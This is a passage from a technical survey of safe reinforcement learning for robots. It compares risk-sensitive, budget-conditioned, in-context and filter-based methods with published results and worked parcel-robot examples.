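| Bold | 0 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 7 | 0 |

The robot never climbed the high step, but the cautious setting reduced its failed attempts from seven to one. On the lower step, the bold setting had the fewest failures. With eight attempts per setting, this could be chance, but it is a reason not to treat the risk setting as a measure of safety.

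### Changing the level while the robot walks

In *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, Zeng and Dixit (2025) use a bandit algorithm to choose the risk level. They trained a separate policy for each level α, maximising average return while keeping the CVaR of the return above a limit. In simulation, the best policy depended on the conditions. With delayed motor commands, the α = 0.05 policy got nearly twice the return of an ordinary policy trained with PPO. The α = 0.25 policy did best with altered floor friction, and the PPO policy did best on a 20-degree slope.

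A test on a real Unitree Go2 compared two risk levels with PPO, using 15 runs per policy on each surface. The "grass" surface was turf with soft cones hidden under it. A run succeeded if the robot stayed on its feet for 80 seconds.

| Surface | Success, α = 0.05 | Success, α = 0.25 | Success, PPO | Reward per second, in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1.05, 1.31, 1.35 |
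| Ramp | 55% | 70% | 30% | 0.95, 1.32, 1.18 |
| Grass | 85% | 60% | 55% | 1.01, 1.14, 1.09 |

To choose among the three policies without changing any weights, the robot runs a bandit algorithm. It tries each policy briefly, then repeatedly selects the one whose average reward plus an uncertainty bonus is highest. The bonus shrinks as a policy collects more trials.

Within about two minutes, the bandit settled on PPO for flat ground and α = 0.25 for the ramp. On the grass, it dropped α = 0.05, the policy that stayed upright most often, because that policy earned the least reward. Zeng and Dixit acknowledge that the bandit selects policies by the training reward and so rejects safer ones that earn less. The trials are also risky, because after 1,250 steps on the ramp the bandit was still choosing PPO, the least reliable policy there, more than half the time.

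*Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Manipulation* (2026) makes the risk level β an input to the policy of a robot that drives around and handles objects, so β can change during deployment. Some navigation systems instead set α automatically, from the lower tail of the predicted returns or from the distance to the nearest obstacle. *Preference-Augmented Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Navigation* (2026) criticizes such rules because they are fixed in advance and their inputs may miss a danger that the sensors only partly detect. Its method scores each action under a set of possible weightings of the predicted returns.

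### Training for budgets nobody has tried

A building manager can express a limit such as "at most five steps near people" as a cost budget, but not as a risk level α, which has no familiar unit. The simplest design adds the budget ε to the policy's inputs and trains the policy at a few values of ε, but this training provides little information about how to act at the values in between.

*Constraint-Conditioned Policy Optimization for Versatile Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) presents CCPO, a three-step method that collects experience at only a few budgets and extends the policy to the others.

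1. It learns action values for reward and for cost, each as a dot product: Q(s, a | ε) = ψ(s, a) · z(ε). This resembles successor features, except that the second vector depends on the budget. All budgets share ψ, so experience at one of them improves the estimates for the others, and only z has to extend to new values.
2. For any budget, including those it never ran, it computes a target distribution over actions:

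   q(a | s, ε) ∝ π(a | s, ε) × exp[ (Q_reward − λ Q_cost) / η ].

Here λ is the penalty per unit of cost, and η controls how strongly better actions gain probability. A small optimisation sets both so that the expected cost stays within ε and q stays close to the current policy. The method then trains the policy network to imitate q at many budgets at once.

All of this happens before deployment. Afterwards the operator enters ε and the network returns an action.

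The second step can produce the mixture, which a rule that always takes the highest score cannot. From the lift, the corridor is worth 81.8 points and takes 18.2 discounted steps, and the back route is worth 74.0 and takes none. If the current policy picks the two equally often and η = 1, a penalty of λ = 0.482 gives the corridor a probability of 27 per cent, which on average uses the five steps allowed.

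Yao and colleagues trained at budgets of 20, 40 and 60 and tested at every multiple of 5 from 10 to 70. In the Circle tasks, a simulated robot earns reward for running in a circle but has to stay inside a narrower safe zone. In the Run tasks, it earns reward for speed and incurs a cost for crossing a boundary or going too fast. The table covers the ten budgets not used in training. "Excess" is the average cost above the budget, counting results within the budget as zero. The blend combines the actions of the two policies trained for the nearest budgets.

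| Task | CCPO: reward | CCPO: excess | Budget as a plain input: reward | Budget as a plain input: excess | Blend: reward | Blend: excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball-Circle | 699 | 0.83 | 767 | 6.29 | 699 | 5.59 |
| Car-Circle | 402 | 1.49 | 331 | 12.74 | 461 | 9.14 |
| Drone-Circle | 626 | 0.47 | 699 | 14.97 | 292 | 7.23 |
| Drone-Run | 456 | 0.33 | 355 | 9.96 | 464 | 60.39 |
| Ant-Run | 660 | 3.25 | 626 | 7.76 | 605 | 0.03 |

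CCPO stayed closest to the budget in four tasks. In Ant-Run, the blend was much safer and its reward was only 8 per cent lower. Across the other four tasks, the blend exceeded the budget by an average of 12.5 even with policies trained at six budgets, compared with 0.7 for CCPO trained at three.

The dot product contributed most to safety. Without it, the excess over all 13 budgets rose from 0.32 to 8.67 in Drone-Circle and from 1.60 to 6.42 in Car-Circle. Removing the second and third steps instead raised it to 2.36 in Drone-Circle and 1.66 in Car-Circle.

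### Asking for a reward and a cost

CCPO learns by trial and error in a simulator. *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) instead uses only recorded runs. It labels each step with the total reward and total cost over the rest of the run. A transformer, the type of network behind language models, then learns to predict the recorded action from these labels, the state and the recent past.

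At deployment, the operator supplies the labels as targets, for example a reward of 80 and a cost of at most 10. After each step, the software subtracts that step's reward and cost from the targets. If the first step brings a reward of 2 and a cost of 1, the next targets are 78 and 9.

The reward and cost targets can conflict. Suppose no recorded run with a cost of 10 or less earned a reward above 60. An agent given a reward target of 80 and a cost target of 10 could then miss either one, and ordinary training doesn't determine which. Liu, Guo and colleagues therefore copy the highest-reward run within the cost limit and relabel the copy as if it had earned 80. The network learns from many such copies to stay within the cost limit and fall short on the reward.

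With a limit of 10, the Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT) kept its average cost within the limit in all five tasks:

| Task | Reward (0 = worst recorded run, 100 = best) | Cost as a share of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Ant-Run | 89.8 | 0.83 |
| Car-Circle | 89.5 | 0.85 |
| Car-Run | 99.0 | 0.45 |
| Drone-Circle | 73.0 | 0.88 |
| Drone-Run | 63.6 | 0.58 |

Without the relabelled copies, the average cost was 1.54 times the limit. Plain imitation of the safe recorded runs also stayed within the limit, but its average reward was 71 instead of 83.

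Later tests were less favourable. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *GAS*, used a different collection of recorded runs and set limits from 10 to 90 per cent of each task's maximum cost. For eight tasks from the same family, they report averages over the three tightest limits (10 to 30 per cent) and the three loosest (70 to 90 per cent). Rewards are shares of the best recorded reward, and costs are shares of the limit:

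| Limits | CDT: reward | CDT: cost | GAS: reward | GAS: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tight | 0.67 | 1.12 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Loose | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.87 |

At tight limits, CDT exceeded its cost budget in five of the eight tasks, by up to 46 per cent in AntCircle. At loose limits, it was too cautious and left about a quarter of the budget unused. In two further tasks with a simulated car, its cost at tight limits was more than double the budget.

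Liu, Li and colleagues trace both faults to imitation. CDT copies whole runs, so it cannot easily join the safe start of one to the efficient end of another. Their method, GAS (Goal-Assisted Stitching), cuts the records into segments of many lengths. It then trains two extra networks to estimate the highest reward achievable from the current state within the requested cost, and the cost that would come with that reward. The policy receives these estimates as realistic goals, along with the operator's targets.

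The highest achievable reward is hard to estimate because the best record may be due to luck. GAS uses expectile regression, which gives more weight to records above the estimate than to records below it. If 99 records have a reward of 60 and one lucky record has a reward of 80, an expectile level of 0.9 gives an estimate of 61.7. A level of 0.99 gives 70, halfway to the lucky record. In the experiments, levels from 0.6 to 0.9 worked well, but at 0.99 the policy exceeded the limits in DroneRun.

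GAS kept its average cost within tight limits in all eight tasks and in four from another benchmark. However, some individual results almost certainly exceeded the limit in tasks such as DroneCircle, where the average cost was 0.96 of the limit with a standard deviation of 0.27. Staying within the limit also reduced reward in the two car tasks, where GAS earned 0.56 and 0.50 against CDT's 0.71 and 0.72.

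GAS gives up the transformer's memory of earlier steps. In CarCircle tests, CDT did about equally well whether it read one step or ten, so giving up memory loses little on that task. A policy without memory will have more trouble on a polished floor, because it can't use earlier steps to tell that the floor is slippery.

### Budgets outside the training range

A new budget is riskier outside the range used in training, as the parcel robot example shows. The robot's best average value from the lift rises by about 0.43 points for each discounted corridor step allowed, up to 18.2 steps. At that point it takes the corridor every time, so a larger budget doesn't raise the value further. Training at budgets of 0, 5 and 10 gives values of 74.0, 76.1 and 78.3, which lie on a straight line. Extending that line gives the correct value of 80.4 at a budget of 15, but at 30 it gives 86.9 instead of 81.8.

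CCPO's theoretical bound on excess cost applies only to budgets within an interval over which the training budgets are evenly spaced. Four of the ten new budgets used to test it (10, 15, 65 and 70) were outside the range 20 to 60. The published averages combine these four with the six inside the range, so they do not show how CCPO performed on each group.

CDT handled overly loose budgets rather well. Its actual cost levelled off when the target exceeded the highest cost in the data. A simpler imitation-learning policy that took a fixed budget as input incurred far higher costs in Car-Run and lost reward in the other tasks.

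A budget that is too tight is more dangerous. *SaFormer* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested that case. Its transformer takes the original limit and the remaining budget as input and proposes a batch of actions. A second network predicts the future cost of each action. The agent discards those that would exceed the remaining budget and takes the one left with the highest expected reward. If none is left, it draws a new batch, which helps only if an acceptable action exists.

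The cost was the total torque on the motors of HalfCheetah, a simulated running body. Within the range of the data, SaFormer met 11 of 12 limits. Some of these were easy to meet. On one dataset, the cost of an unconstrained policy was already within 1 per cent of the strictest limit. SaFormer missed a limit of 3,928, with a cost of 4,203. Examples were scarce at that limit, which only a tenth of about 200 recorded runs had met.

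Zhang and colleagues then removed every run with a cost below 3,928 and tested the agent with lower limits. At a limit of 3,900 the cost was 4,164, and at 3,700 it was 4,046. Lowering the limit still reduced the cost, but the agent never met the limit. It met all the limits after fine-tuning on 200 new runs, but an operator who has to keep the weights frozen can't do this. Such an operator could refuse budgets below the range that passed testing and use a fallback controller instead.

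### Harms that no setting reaches

A risk level, like a penalty on variance, cannot make the robot avoid loose panels if none fell during training. The predicted chance of a panel falling is then zero, and multiplying it by 1/α leaves it at zero.

A budget also limits only the risks that the cost function counts. If a robot's cost function counts only steps near people, a step under loose panels adds nothing to the total, so even a budget of zero would allow it. SaFormer's second check would not catch the mistake, because its cost predictor learned from the same records. Engineers could relabel those records with a new cost, as Zhang and colleagues did for torque, but they would then have to retrain the networks.

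Tightening the wrong budget can make matters worse. When the manager closes the corridor, people use the back route instead, so a stricter limit on steps near people gives the robot another reason to take the closed corridor.

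## Adapting through the experience the policy reads

A tighter budget cannot steer the parcel robot round an obstacle whose position it does not know. But if each collision registers as a cost, the robot can hit the obstacle once and avoid it on later deliveries, provided its policy reads a record of what has happened. In-context reinforcement learning trains policies to use such a record. The weights θ stay fixed, and the policy chooses its actions from

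π(a | s, H; θ), where H lists the states, actions, rewards and costs of all earlier episodes and of the current one so far.

H grows with every step, so the same weights can produce a better route on the tenth delivery than on the first. The robot's computer only has to run the network.

### How a frozen network learns to use its history

Engineers can train such a policy by imitation. In algorithm distillation, they run an ordinary learning algorithm on many tasks and save its whole history, from the first episode to the last. A transformer then learns to predict each action from the history before it. Because the recorded behaviour improves over time, a network that imitates it accurately must also improve.

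The alternative is to train the policy by trial and error across many tasks, adding up the return over a series of episodes in each task. Exploring in the first of 50 episodes is then worthwhile if it improves the next 49 enough to outweigh any loss in the first.

Researchers suspect that these networks run a learning algorithm of their own each time they process the record. Older methods mostly identified the training task most similar to the new one and acted as they would on that task, which works badly when no training task is similar.

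### A cost limit on every episode

An agent that learns by trying things tends to do the most harm at the start. *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* presents SCARED, a training method that therefore limits the cost of each episode separately. If Gₖ is the return of episode k, Cₖ its total cost and B the budget, the task is to

maximise E[ G₁ + G₂ + … + G_K ], subject to E[ Cₖ ] ≤ B for every episode k.

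The later filter by Kwon and colleagues, all of whom also worked on SCARED, uses a weaker limit that applies only to the average cost over all K episodes. With a budget of 5 and 20 episodes, an agent could incur a cost of 20 in each of the first five episodes and none afterwards. It would meet the average limit exactly but break SCARED's per-episode limit five times.

The policy also receives its cost-to-go, which is the budget remaining in the current episode. This resets to B when the next episode begins. Training covers a range of starting budgets.

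To enforce the limits, the standard approach would give each episode its own penalty multiplier. The number of test episodes would then have to be known before training, and multipliers for late episodes would get fewer updates whenever a training run was short. SCARED uses a single multiplier λ and penalises only overspending:

E[ G₁ + … + G_K ] − λ × Σ max(0, E[ Cₖ ] − B).

Suppose the budget is 5 and three episodes cost 9, 6 and 2 on average. They exceed the budget by 4, 1 and 0, so the penalty is 5λ. Without the cut-off at zero, the third episode would earn a credit of 3 for its thrift and the penalty would shrink to 2λ. After each change to the policy, the algorithm adjusts λ according to the worst episode:

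λ ← max(0, λ + η × the largest value of E[ Cₖ ] − B), where η is a small step size.

Here λ rises by 4η. It keeps rising while any episode is over budget and falls when every episode is under budget.

The researchers prove that if the policy and λ both stop changing during training, the policy earns the most reward possible while keeping every episode within budget. The proof assumes that such a policy exists and that the constrained problem has a standard property called zero duality gap. It does not guarantee that training will reach this point, or that a policy trained on some layouts will be safe on others.

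The training code is stricter than the formula. It penalises every episode whose actual cost exceeded the budget, even if the average cost was within budget, and it updates λ from the most expensive episode in each sampled record.

### Finding obstacles in the dark

SafeDarkRoom, the simplest test, is a 9 by 9 grid with 25 obstacles and a goal. The agent perceives only its own position. It starts in the middle, has 30 steps to reach the goal, and incurs a cost of 1 each time it steps on an obstacle. It gets 50 episodes on the same layout. SafeDarkMujoco is a continuous version with two simulated robots, Point and Car. The robots sense their own position and movement but have no range sensor, so they too discover an obstacle only by running into it.

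Obstacles and goals tended to lie near the centre in training and near the edge in testing, so the agent had to extrapolate rather than interpolate between layouts it knew. The chance of an obstacle at distance d from the centre was proportional to e^(−αd) in training and e^(αd) in testing. The researchers prove that the two distributions separate completely as α grows without limit. At α = 0.5, the value they used, the formula still gives an overlap of about half for a single obstacle on the grid.

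As the record grew, SCARED's return rose and its cost fell in both of these environments and in a third, where simulated bodies had to run at speeds left out of training. The published results are curves without exact figures. The researchers also tested budgets from 1 to 10 in SafeDarkRoom and from 10 to 50 in SafeDarkMujoco, all within the training ranges. Larger budgets brought higher returns, and nearly all episodes stayed within their limit.

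A budget of 1 is feasible even in an unknown room because squares the agent has already crossed without a collision are safe. After its one permitted collision, the agent can step back and keep to those squares for the rest of the episode.

Algorithm distillation with cost records learned more slowly in SafeDarkRoom. In SafeDarkMujoco, it reached the goal more often over time but did not reduce its collisions. With the simulated Ant, its cost rose and its return fell. It had used about four million steps of experience for SafeDarkRoom, compared with one million for SCARED.

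The other two methods compared with SCARED came from safe meta-learning, which trains starting weights that need only a few gradient steps to suit a new task. Both could update their weights during the test, but SCARED still did better overall. One, SafeMeta, earned high returns on the running tasks but did not reduce its safety violations. Changing the requested budget had no clear effect on either method. The comparison may be uneven, because the researchers describe SafeMeta's network of 205,510 weights as comparable to SCARED's, which they elsewhere say has about six million. Size alone probably does not explain the result, since SCARED performed about as well with smaller and larger networks.

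### What each lesson costs

SCARED learns where the obstacles are by hitting them. A budget of 5 per episode permits up to 250 collisions over the 50 test episodes. That may be acceptable for a robot that bumps into cardboard boxes, but it would be clearly unacceptable if the obstacles were people.

Suppose a robot meets a hazard once per delivery and takes damage h each time. Over K deliveries, the total damage is Kh under a policy without memory, but only h under one that reads its history, because it recognises the place and avoids it after the first encounter. The damage avoided, (K − 1)h, grows with the number of deliveries the robot survives. The robot does not survive its first contact with the live cable, so in that case reading the history prevents no damage.

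Rare harms are also hard to learn this way. If a loose panel falls on 1 trip in 100, the robot has a 61 per cent chance of making 50 trips without incident, and its record would then look the same as one from a safe corridor. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, 50 uneventful trips are compatible with a risk as high as 6 per cent per trip.

The robot can also lose its record of earlier collisions. SCARED's network reads 1,500 steps, which is exactly 50 episodes of 30 steps in SafeDarkRoom or 20 episodes of 75 steps in the other tests, so nothing had to drop out of the record during an evaluation. A parcel robot with 30-step deliveries would lose the record of a collision after 50 more deliveries and might then drive into the same obstacle again. Shortening the window to 150 steps made SCARED perform worse. A longer window postpones the problem, and engineers could solve it for fixed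 hazards by storing each collision on a permanent map.

All of this requires a cost signal after deployment. The researchers say their method does not eliminate risks that the cost function omits, and they recommend using it with human oversight.

### Imagined experience as a prompt

An agent might learn from imagined experience when real experience is too hard to collect. *Lyapunov-Guided Self-Alignment* (Han, Kim and Lee, 2026) presents SAS (Self-Alignment for Safety). SAS starts from a decision transformer like the Constrained Decision Transformer, but without a cost target. An added component predicts the next state, so the network can continue a run without moving the robot.

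SAS judges these imagined runs by how familiar their states are. It defines an energy

E(s, a) = −log ρ̂(s, a), where ρ̂ is the estimated occupancy under the trained model.

Common situations have low energy and rare ones have high energy. The idea comes from Lyapunov functions, which engineers use to show that a system will stay within bounds. A Lyapunov function G is zero at some resting point, positive everywhere else, and never increases as the system moves. A system that starts with G below some level c can therefore never rise above it. An earlier method, the Lyapunov density model, builds such a function from recorded data:

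G(s, a) = max{ E(s, a), γ E[ the lowest G available in the next state ] }.

An action scores badly if it is itself unfamiliar, or if it leads somewhere from which even the best next choice ends in unfamiliar territory. SAS avoids training this function and approximates the test with samples:

1. From the robot's starting state, the network imagines five runs.
2. In each run, the software finds the step with the highest energy. It keeps the run whose highest energy is lowest.
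3. It cuts out the five steps leading up to that point and places them in front of the network's input as a prompt.
4. With this prompt in place, the network imagines five more runs. The software counts the steps of each that satisfy the Lyapunov condition, G(now) ≥ G(next).
5. It takes a new five-step prompt from the run with the highest count, and the robot starts work.

Suppose the rarest moments in three imagined deliveries have occupancies of 0.02, 0.10 and 0.001. Their energies are 3.9, 2.3 and 6.9, and step 2 keeps the second delivery.

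Step 4 has a sign problem. Han and colleagues define their version of G as a constant minus the energy E, so G falls when E rises. Taken literally, the condition rewards steps towards less familiar states. But when they discuss a test with hazards, they treat high G as dangerous, which requires the opposite sign. Anyone who reimplements the method first has to decide which sign to use.

### Fewer contacts, but seldom none

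The main tests used 12 tasks from Safety Gymnasium, in which two simulated robots drive to goals, push boxes or press buttons among hazards. The table averages the published results over these tasks. Cost is a share of the limit, and the last column counts every episode with any cost.

| Prompt given to the decision transformer | Reward | Cost | Episodes with any cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.37 | 1.24 | 89% |
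| A random run | 0.39 | 1.13 | 90% |
| The run with the highest peak energy | 0.37 | 1.17 | 88% |
| SAS | 0.40 | 1.03 | 87% |

SAS reduced the cost in 11 of the 12 tasks, so the improvement is unlikely to be chance. But a random prompt achieved more than half of that improvement, and even a prompt chosen for being unfamiliar helped. The selection rule contributes something, since SAS had a lower cost than the random prompt in 11 tasks. With SAS, the robot still touched a hazard in almost nine out of ten episodes, so the method is unsuitable for preventing harm that must not happen even once.

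SAS helped the Constrained Decision Transformer more. Its average cost on the same tasks fell from 1.18 to 0.90 with no loss of reward, and the number of tasks over the limit fell from nine to three. On eight tasks from another collection, Bullet-Safety-Gym, the average cost fell from 1.04 to 0.37, partly because the policy did less, and the reward fell by half, from 0.68 to 0.34.

In tests with simulated legged robots, where failure means falling over, SAS cut the failure rate of a humanoid trained on expert data from 20 to 10 per cent. With medium-quality data, SAS cut the humanoid's failure rate only from 97 to 87 per cent, and the one-legged Hopper fell every time with or without SAS.

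Han and colleagues also give a bound on the chance that the selected run leaves the familiar region. If p is the chance that one step is too unfamiliar, the first part of their proof uses p^(NT) for N imagined runs of T steps. That is the chance that every step of every run is too unfamiliar. The selection already fails if each run contains a single such step, and on the proof's own assumption of independent steps this has a probability of

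[ 1 − (1 − p)^T ]^N.

With p = 0.1, T = 10 and N = 5, the result is 12 per cent, whereas the published term, p^(NT), is 10⁻⁵⁰. Longer runs also make failure more likely, although the published term shrinks as T grows. Imagining more runs should help in theory, but in the experiments 100 runs did about as well as five and raised the cost in one task.

### Familiar states are not always safe

The bound concerns only how familiar states are, and SAS assumes that familiar states are safe. Han and colleagues argue that the data came from experts, who mostly avoid danger. A policy that keeps its total cost low must spend little time in high-cost states, but familiar states can be presumed safe only if the recorded behaviour was safe to begin with.

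Their own datasets cast doubt on this. The tests used cost limits of 20, 40 and 80, while the highest cost of any recorded run in each Safety Gymnasium dataset was between 100 and 400. A policy that imitated all the recorded runs exceeded the limit in six of the 12 tasks, while a policy that imitated only the safe runs exceeded it in one task.

If unsafe behaviour is common in the data, SAS will tend to select it. Suppose 70 per cent of the parcel robot's recorded deliveries used the corridor and 30 per cent went round the back. Calculated from these frequencies alone, the corridor has an energy of 0.36 and the back route 1.20. Neither number changes when the panels come loose, so SAS continues to recommend the corridor. Engineers could remove dangerous runs before training, but the corridor was still safe then.

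SAS also misses changes in dynamics, because it chooses its prompt from runs that the trained model simulates from the starting state, and that model still predicts normal grip on a polished floor. Han and colleagues evaluated SAS on the tasks that their data came from, so the results show that a good prompt can make an existing policy somewhat more careful, but not whether it helps with a new risk.

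### Reading the physics from a short record

A record of real experience can show that the physics has changed even if it contains no harm. *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Behavioral Foundation Models to Unseen Dynamics* (Bobrin, Zisman and colleagues, 2025) uses such a record to extend forward-backward models, which assume a single set of dynamics. A forward-backward model trained on a mixture of dynamics averages the possible futures. For example, if the left door is open in half of the training buildings and the right door in the other half, the model may send the robot into the wall between them.

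Their method, Belief-FB, adds a transformer that reads a set of transitions (state, action, next state) and condenses them into a vector h. Training requires h to help predict the next state, so it has to capture hidden facts such as wind, friction or the position of the walls. The forward network then takes h as an extra input:

Q(s, a) ≈ F(s, a, h, z) · z, where z still encodes the reward.

A second version, Rotation-FB, samples z from a cone around h during training. Policies for different physics then occupy different regions of the vector space and interfere less with one another.

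At deployment the agent makes one exploratory run with random actions and no rewards. The transformer computes h, and all weights stay fixed. The next table shows results under conditions left out of training, with the last column for comparison. Scores are returns in the ant task and success rates in the two mazes.

| Task and hidden condition | Standard model | Belief-FB | Rotation-FB | Rotation-FB, conditions from training |
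|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four rooms, position of walls and doors | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Continuous maze, position of walls | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.88 |
| Ant, wind direction | 250 | 550 | 640 | 740 |
| Object manipulation, friction | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.70 |

The friction test most resembles the polished floor, since training covered friction values from 0.4 to 1.0 and testing used 0.1 to 0.3. A model given a label identifying each training environment did best in those environments, with success rates of 0.90 and 0.92 in the mazes, but failed almost completely in new ones. Inferring h from behaviour was therefore much more useful in new environments than having a label.

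This method could suit the parcel robot because h and z can change separately. The manager could mark a corridor as closed through z while the robot infers the floor's grip and encodes it in h. Bobrin and colleagues did not test that combination, and they measured success and return but not harm.

The exploratory run is another problem. In the mazes, performance was poor when the transformer read less than one full episode, which was 100 steps in the four rooms. Making 100 random movements on a slippery floor is itself risky, and Bobrin and colleagues expect random exploration to miss important states in more complex environments. Their method also assumes that the hidden condition stays the same during an episode, so a floor that gets wet halfway through a delivery requires a new exploratory run. Safety filters can use similar estimates of hidden conditions.

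### Learning from how an action failed

A robot that lifts an uneven bar away from its balance point sees which end drops, and so which way to move its grip. A cost of 1 would show only that the lift failed. If the balance point lies in one of 15 equal segments, the robot may need 15 attempts to find it from the cost alone, but at most four if it sees which end drops.

Li, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Scouting the Dynamics Gap*, use this kind of feedback in a system called SCOUT. A policy and a dynamics model share a short vector q, the robot's present belief about hidden physics. After each attempt, the dynamics model's prediction of the outcome differs from what the robot observed. SCOUT adjusts q to reduce the error over all attempts so far:

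q ← q − α × (gradient of the mean squared prediction error), where α is the step size.

The policy reads the new q and changes its next action. Engineers train all the networks and the starting value q₀ so that a better prediction also leads to a better action. The training histories include wrong actions because the robot will have to learn from them.

SCOUT keeps all network weights frozen at deployment but changes q by gradient descent, starting from a learned value, q₀. This still counts as zero-update adaptation for the same reason that fitted coefficients do, and resetting q to q₀ restores the original agent. Unlike SCARED, SCOUT has to compute gradients during operation. Five adjustments took 0.05 seconds in a door-opening test, which is fast enough between attempts at a door but might be too slow for a robot that is already sliding.

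Li and colleagues also built a version that reads the history directly and needs no gradients. The first three rows give the average number of attempts before success over 400 trials, and the last gives the share of doors fully opened within 20 steps:

| Task | No adaptation | Reads history | SCOUT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slide a brick with unknown friction | 6.39 | 3.92 | 3.37 |
| Push an uneven bar | 7.95 | 4.65 | 4.14 |
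| Lift an uneven bar | 4.96 | 3.36 | 2.83 |
| Open doors that look alike | 61% | 68% | 97% |

Most of the improvement on the brick and the bars came from reading the history. The gradient steps mattered much more for the doors. Li and colleagues suspect that the doors' longer histories were too much for a network to summarise in one pass.

They then left two of the five ranges of friction or balance point out of training. SCOUT needed 3.36 attempts for bricks in the missing ranges, close to the 3.14 it needed in the ranges it had trained on. For lifting the bar, the number of attempts roughly doubled, from 2.25 to 4.56. That was only slightly better than the 4.96 attempts of a policy that could not adapt but had trained on the full range. With a real bar, SCOUT reduced the average number of lifts from 3.0–3.6 to 1.8–2.7, depending on where the weight lay. Even so, the robot typically failed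 about once before it succeeded, so the method suits objects that can survive a drop.

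## Blocking unsafe actions with a filter that adapts

When even one failure is unacceptable, a safety filter has to check each action before the robot carries it out. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) divides a filter into three parts: a monitor that computes a safety margin, a fallback policy, and a rule for when the fallback takes over. The filter needs only the policy's proposed actions, so engineers can add one to a policy whose weights they cannot change.

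The designers of an ordinary filter specify in advance which states count as failures and what each action is expected to do. Suppose the parcel robot drives at 1.5 metres per second and its filter brakes 30 centimetres before any obstacle. With a friction coefficient of 0.5, the robot stops in 23 centimetres. On a polished floor with a coefficient of 0.1, it needs 1.15 metres and hits the obstacle. *LBA-CBF* (2026) warns that an unknown load, a gust of wind or a loss of grip can undermine a filter in this way just when safety matters most. The loose panels cause a different problem. The robot can still stop in time, but its filter does not count standing under a panel as a failure.

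### Turning past errors into a margin

A filter that predicts where the robot will be after its next step has to allow for error in that prediction. Conformal prediction sets the allowance from past errors. The operator chooses a failure rate δ, and the bound Γ on the next error is the q-th smallest of t past errors, where

q = (t + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up.

With δ = 2 per cent and 199 past errors, q is 200 × 0.98 = 196, so the bound is the 196th smallest error. If the next error is equally likely to take any rank among all 200, it has a 98 per cent chance of falling within this bound. With 49 past errors, q is 49, so the bound is the largest error. With 48, q rounds up to 49, but there is no 49th error, so the method gives no finite bound.

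The argument requires exchangeability, which *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) defines as a joint distribution that stays the same however one reorders the data. This assumption is doubtful even on an unchanged floor, because each of the robot's states depends on the one before, and it fails once the floor is polished. A longer record of normal driving then makes the robot slower to react. Suppose every error on the polished floor is 10 centimetres and every earlier error was smaller. With 199 earlier errors on record, the bound is too low for the first four slides, then rises to 10 centimetres. With 9,999 earlier errors, it stays too low for 204 slides.

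Adaptive conformal inference adjusts the failure rate as it goes. It starts with α at the target rate α\* and updates it after each step:

α ← α + λ(α\* − miss), where miss is 1 if the error exceeded the bound and 0 if it did not.

With a target of 0.02 and a step size λ of 0.005, each miss lowers α by 0.0049 and each success raises it by 0.0001. A lower α gives a wider bound. Five misses in a row push α below zero, which makes the bound infinite, so the filter has to treat any outcome as possible.

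*When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) restates a guarantee for this rule that does not need exchangeability. Over T steps, the share of misses differs from the target by at most (0.98 + λ)/(Tλ) in this example. This limit is 20 percentage points after 1,000 steps and 2 points after 10,000. With λ = 0.05, the limit is 2 points after only 1,000 steps, but a single miss at the start makes the bound infinite for the next 30 steps. The guarantee covers only the average, so all the misses could fall on the few steps that the robot takes next to a person.

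The rule works only if each error can be observed, which is not always possible when a robot is also adapting its model of the dynamics. *Staggered Integral Online Conformal Prediction for Safe Dynamics Adaptation* (2026) therefore measures the model's error over a short stretch of movement once that stretch has ended, then uses the result to set the bound for the next one.

### Refitting the physics before each check

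*Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* combines a conformal margin with a model that adapts to changes in the physics. The model is the weighted sum of fixed neural networks introduced earlier, and the robot refits only the sum's coefficients.

In the simplest case there is one network, which returns the distance that the robot commands. Suppose the robot commands steps of 10, 20 and 10 centimetres on a polished floor and moves 14, 29 and 15. Least squares gives the coefficient

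b = (10 × 14 + 20 × 29 + 10 × 15) / (10² + 20² + 10²) = 1.45,

so the robot now expects to travel 45 per cent farther than it commands. In the published system, the networks predict the whole next state, and the policy also receives the coefficients as input. Fitting k coefficients requires inverting a k × k matrix, which takes little time for the 3 to 12 coefficients that the researchers tried.

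At each step, the shield works as follows:

1. If the robot is too far from every hazard to reach one in a single step, the policy acts without further checks.
2. Otherwise, the software samples N candidate actions from the policy.
3. The model predicts the next state for each candidate.
4. Each candidate gets the score ν − 2LΓ. Here ν is the predicted safety margin, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle minus a keep-out distance, and L is the fastest rate at which ν can change. The bound Γ counts twice because the predicted positions of the robot and the obstacle may both be wrong.
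5. If any candidates score above zero, the shield picks one at random from the best few. If none does, it takes the candidate with the highest score anyway.

Suppose a pole stands 60 centimetres ahead of the robot, the keep-out distance is 20 centimetres, Γ is 4 and L is 1. With the dry-floor coefficient, b = 1, a 30-centimetre command scores 60 − 30 − 20 − 8 = 2 and passes. On the polished floor, that command would leave the robot 16.5 centimetres from the pole, inside the keep-out zone. With the polished-floor coefficient, b = 1.45, the same command scores −11.5 and the shield blocks it, while a 20-centimetre command scores 3 and passes.

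The shield is weakest during the first 100 steps of every episode, when it collects errors and applies no conformal margin. The parcel robot's deliveries take 20 or 30 steps, so the shield would never apply the margin unless the robot kept the collected errors from one delivery to the next. The method also assumes that the physics stays the same within an episode.

### How much of the gain comes from the shield

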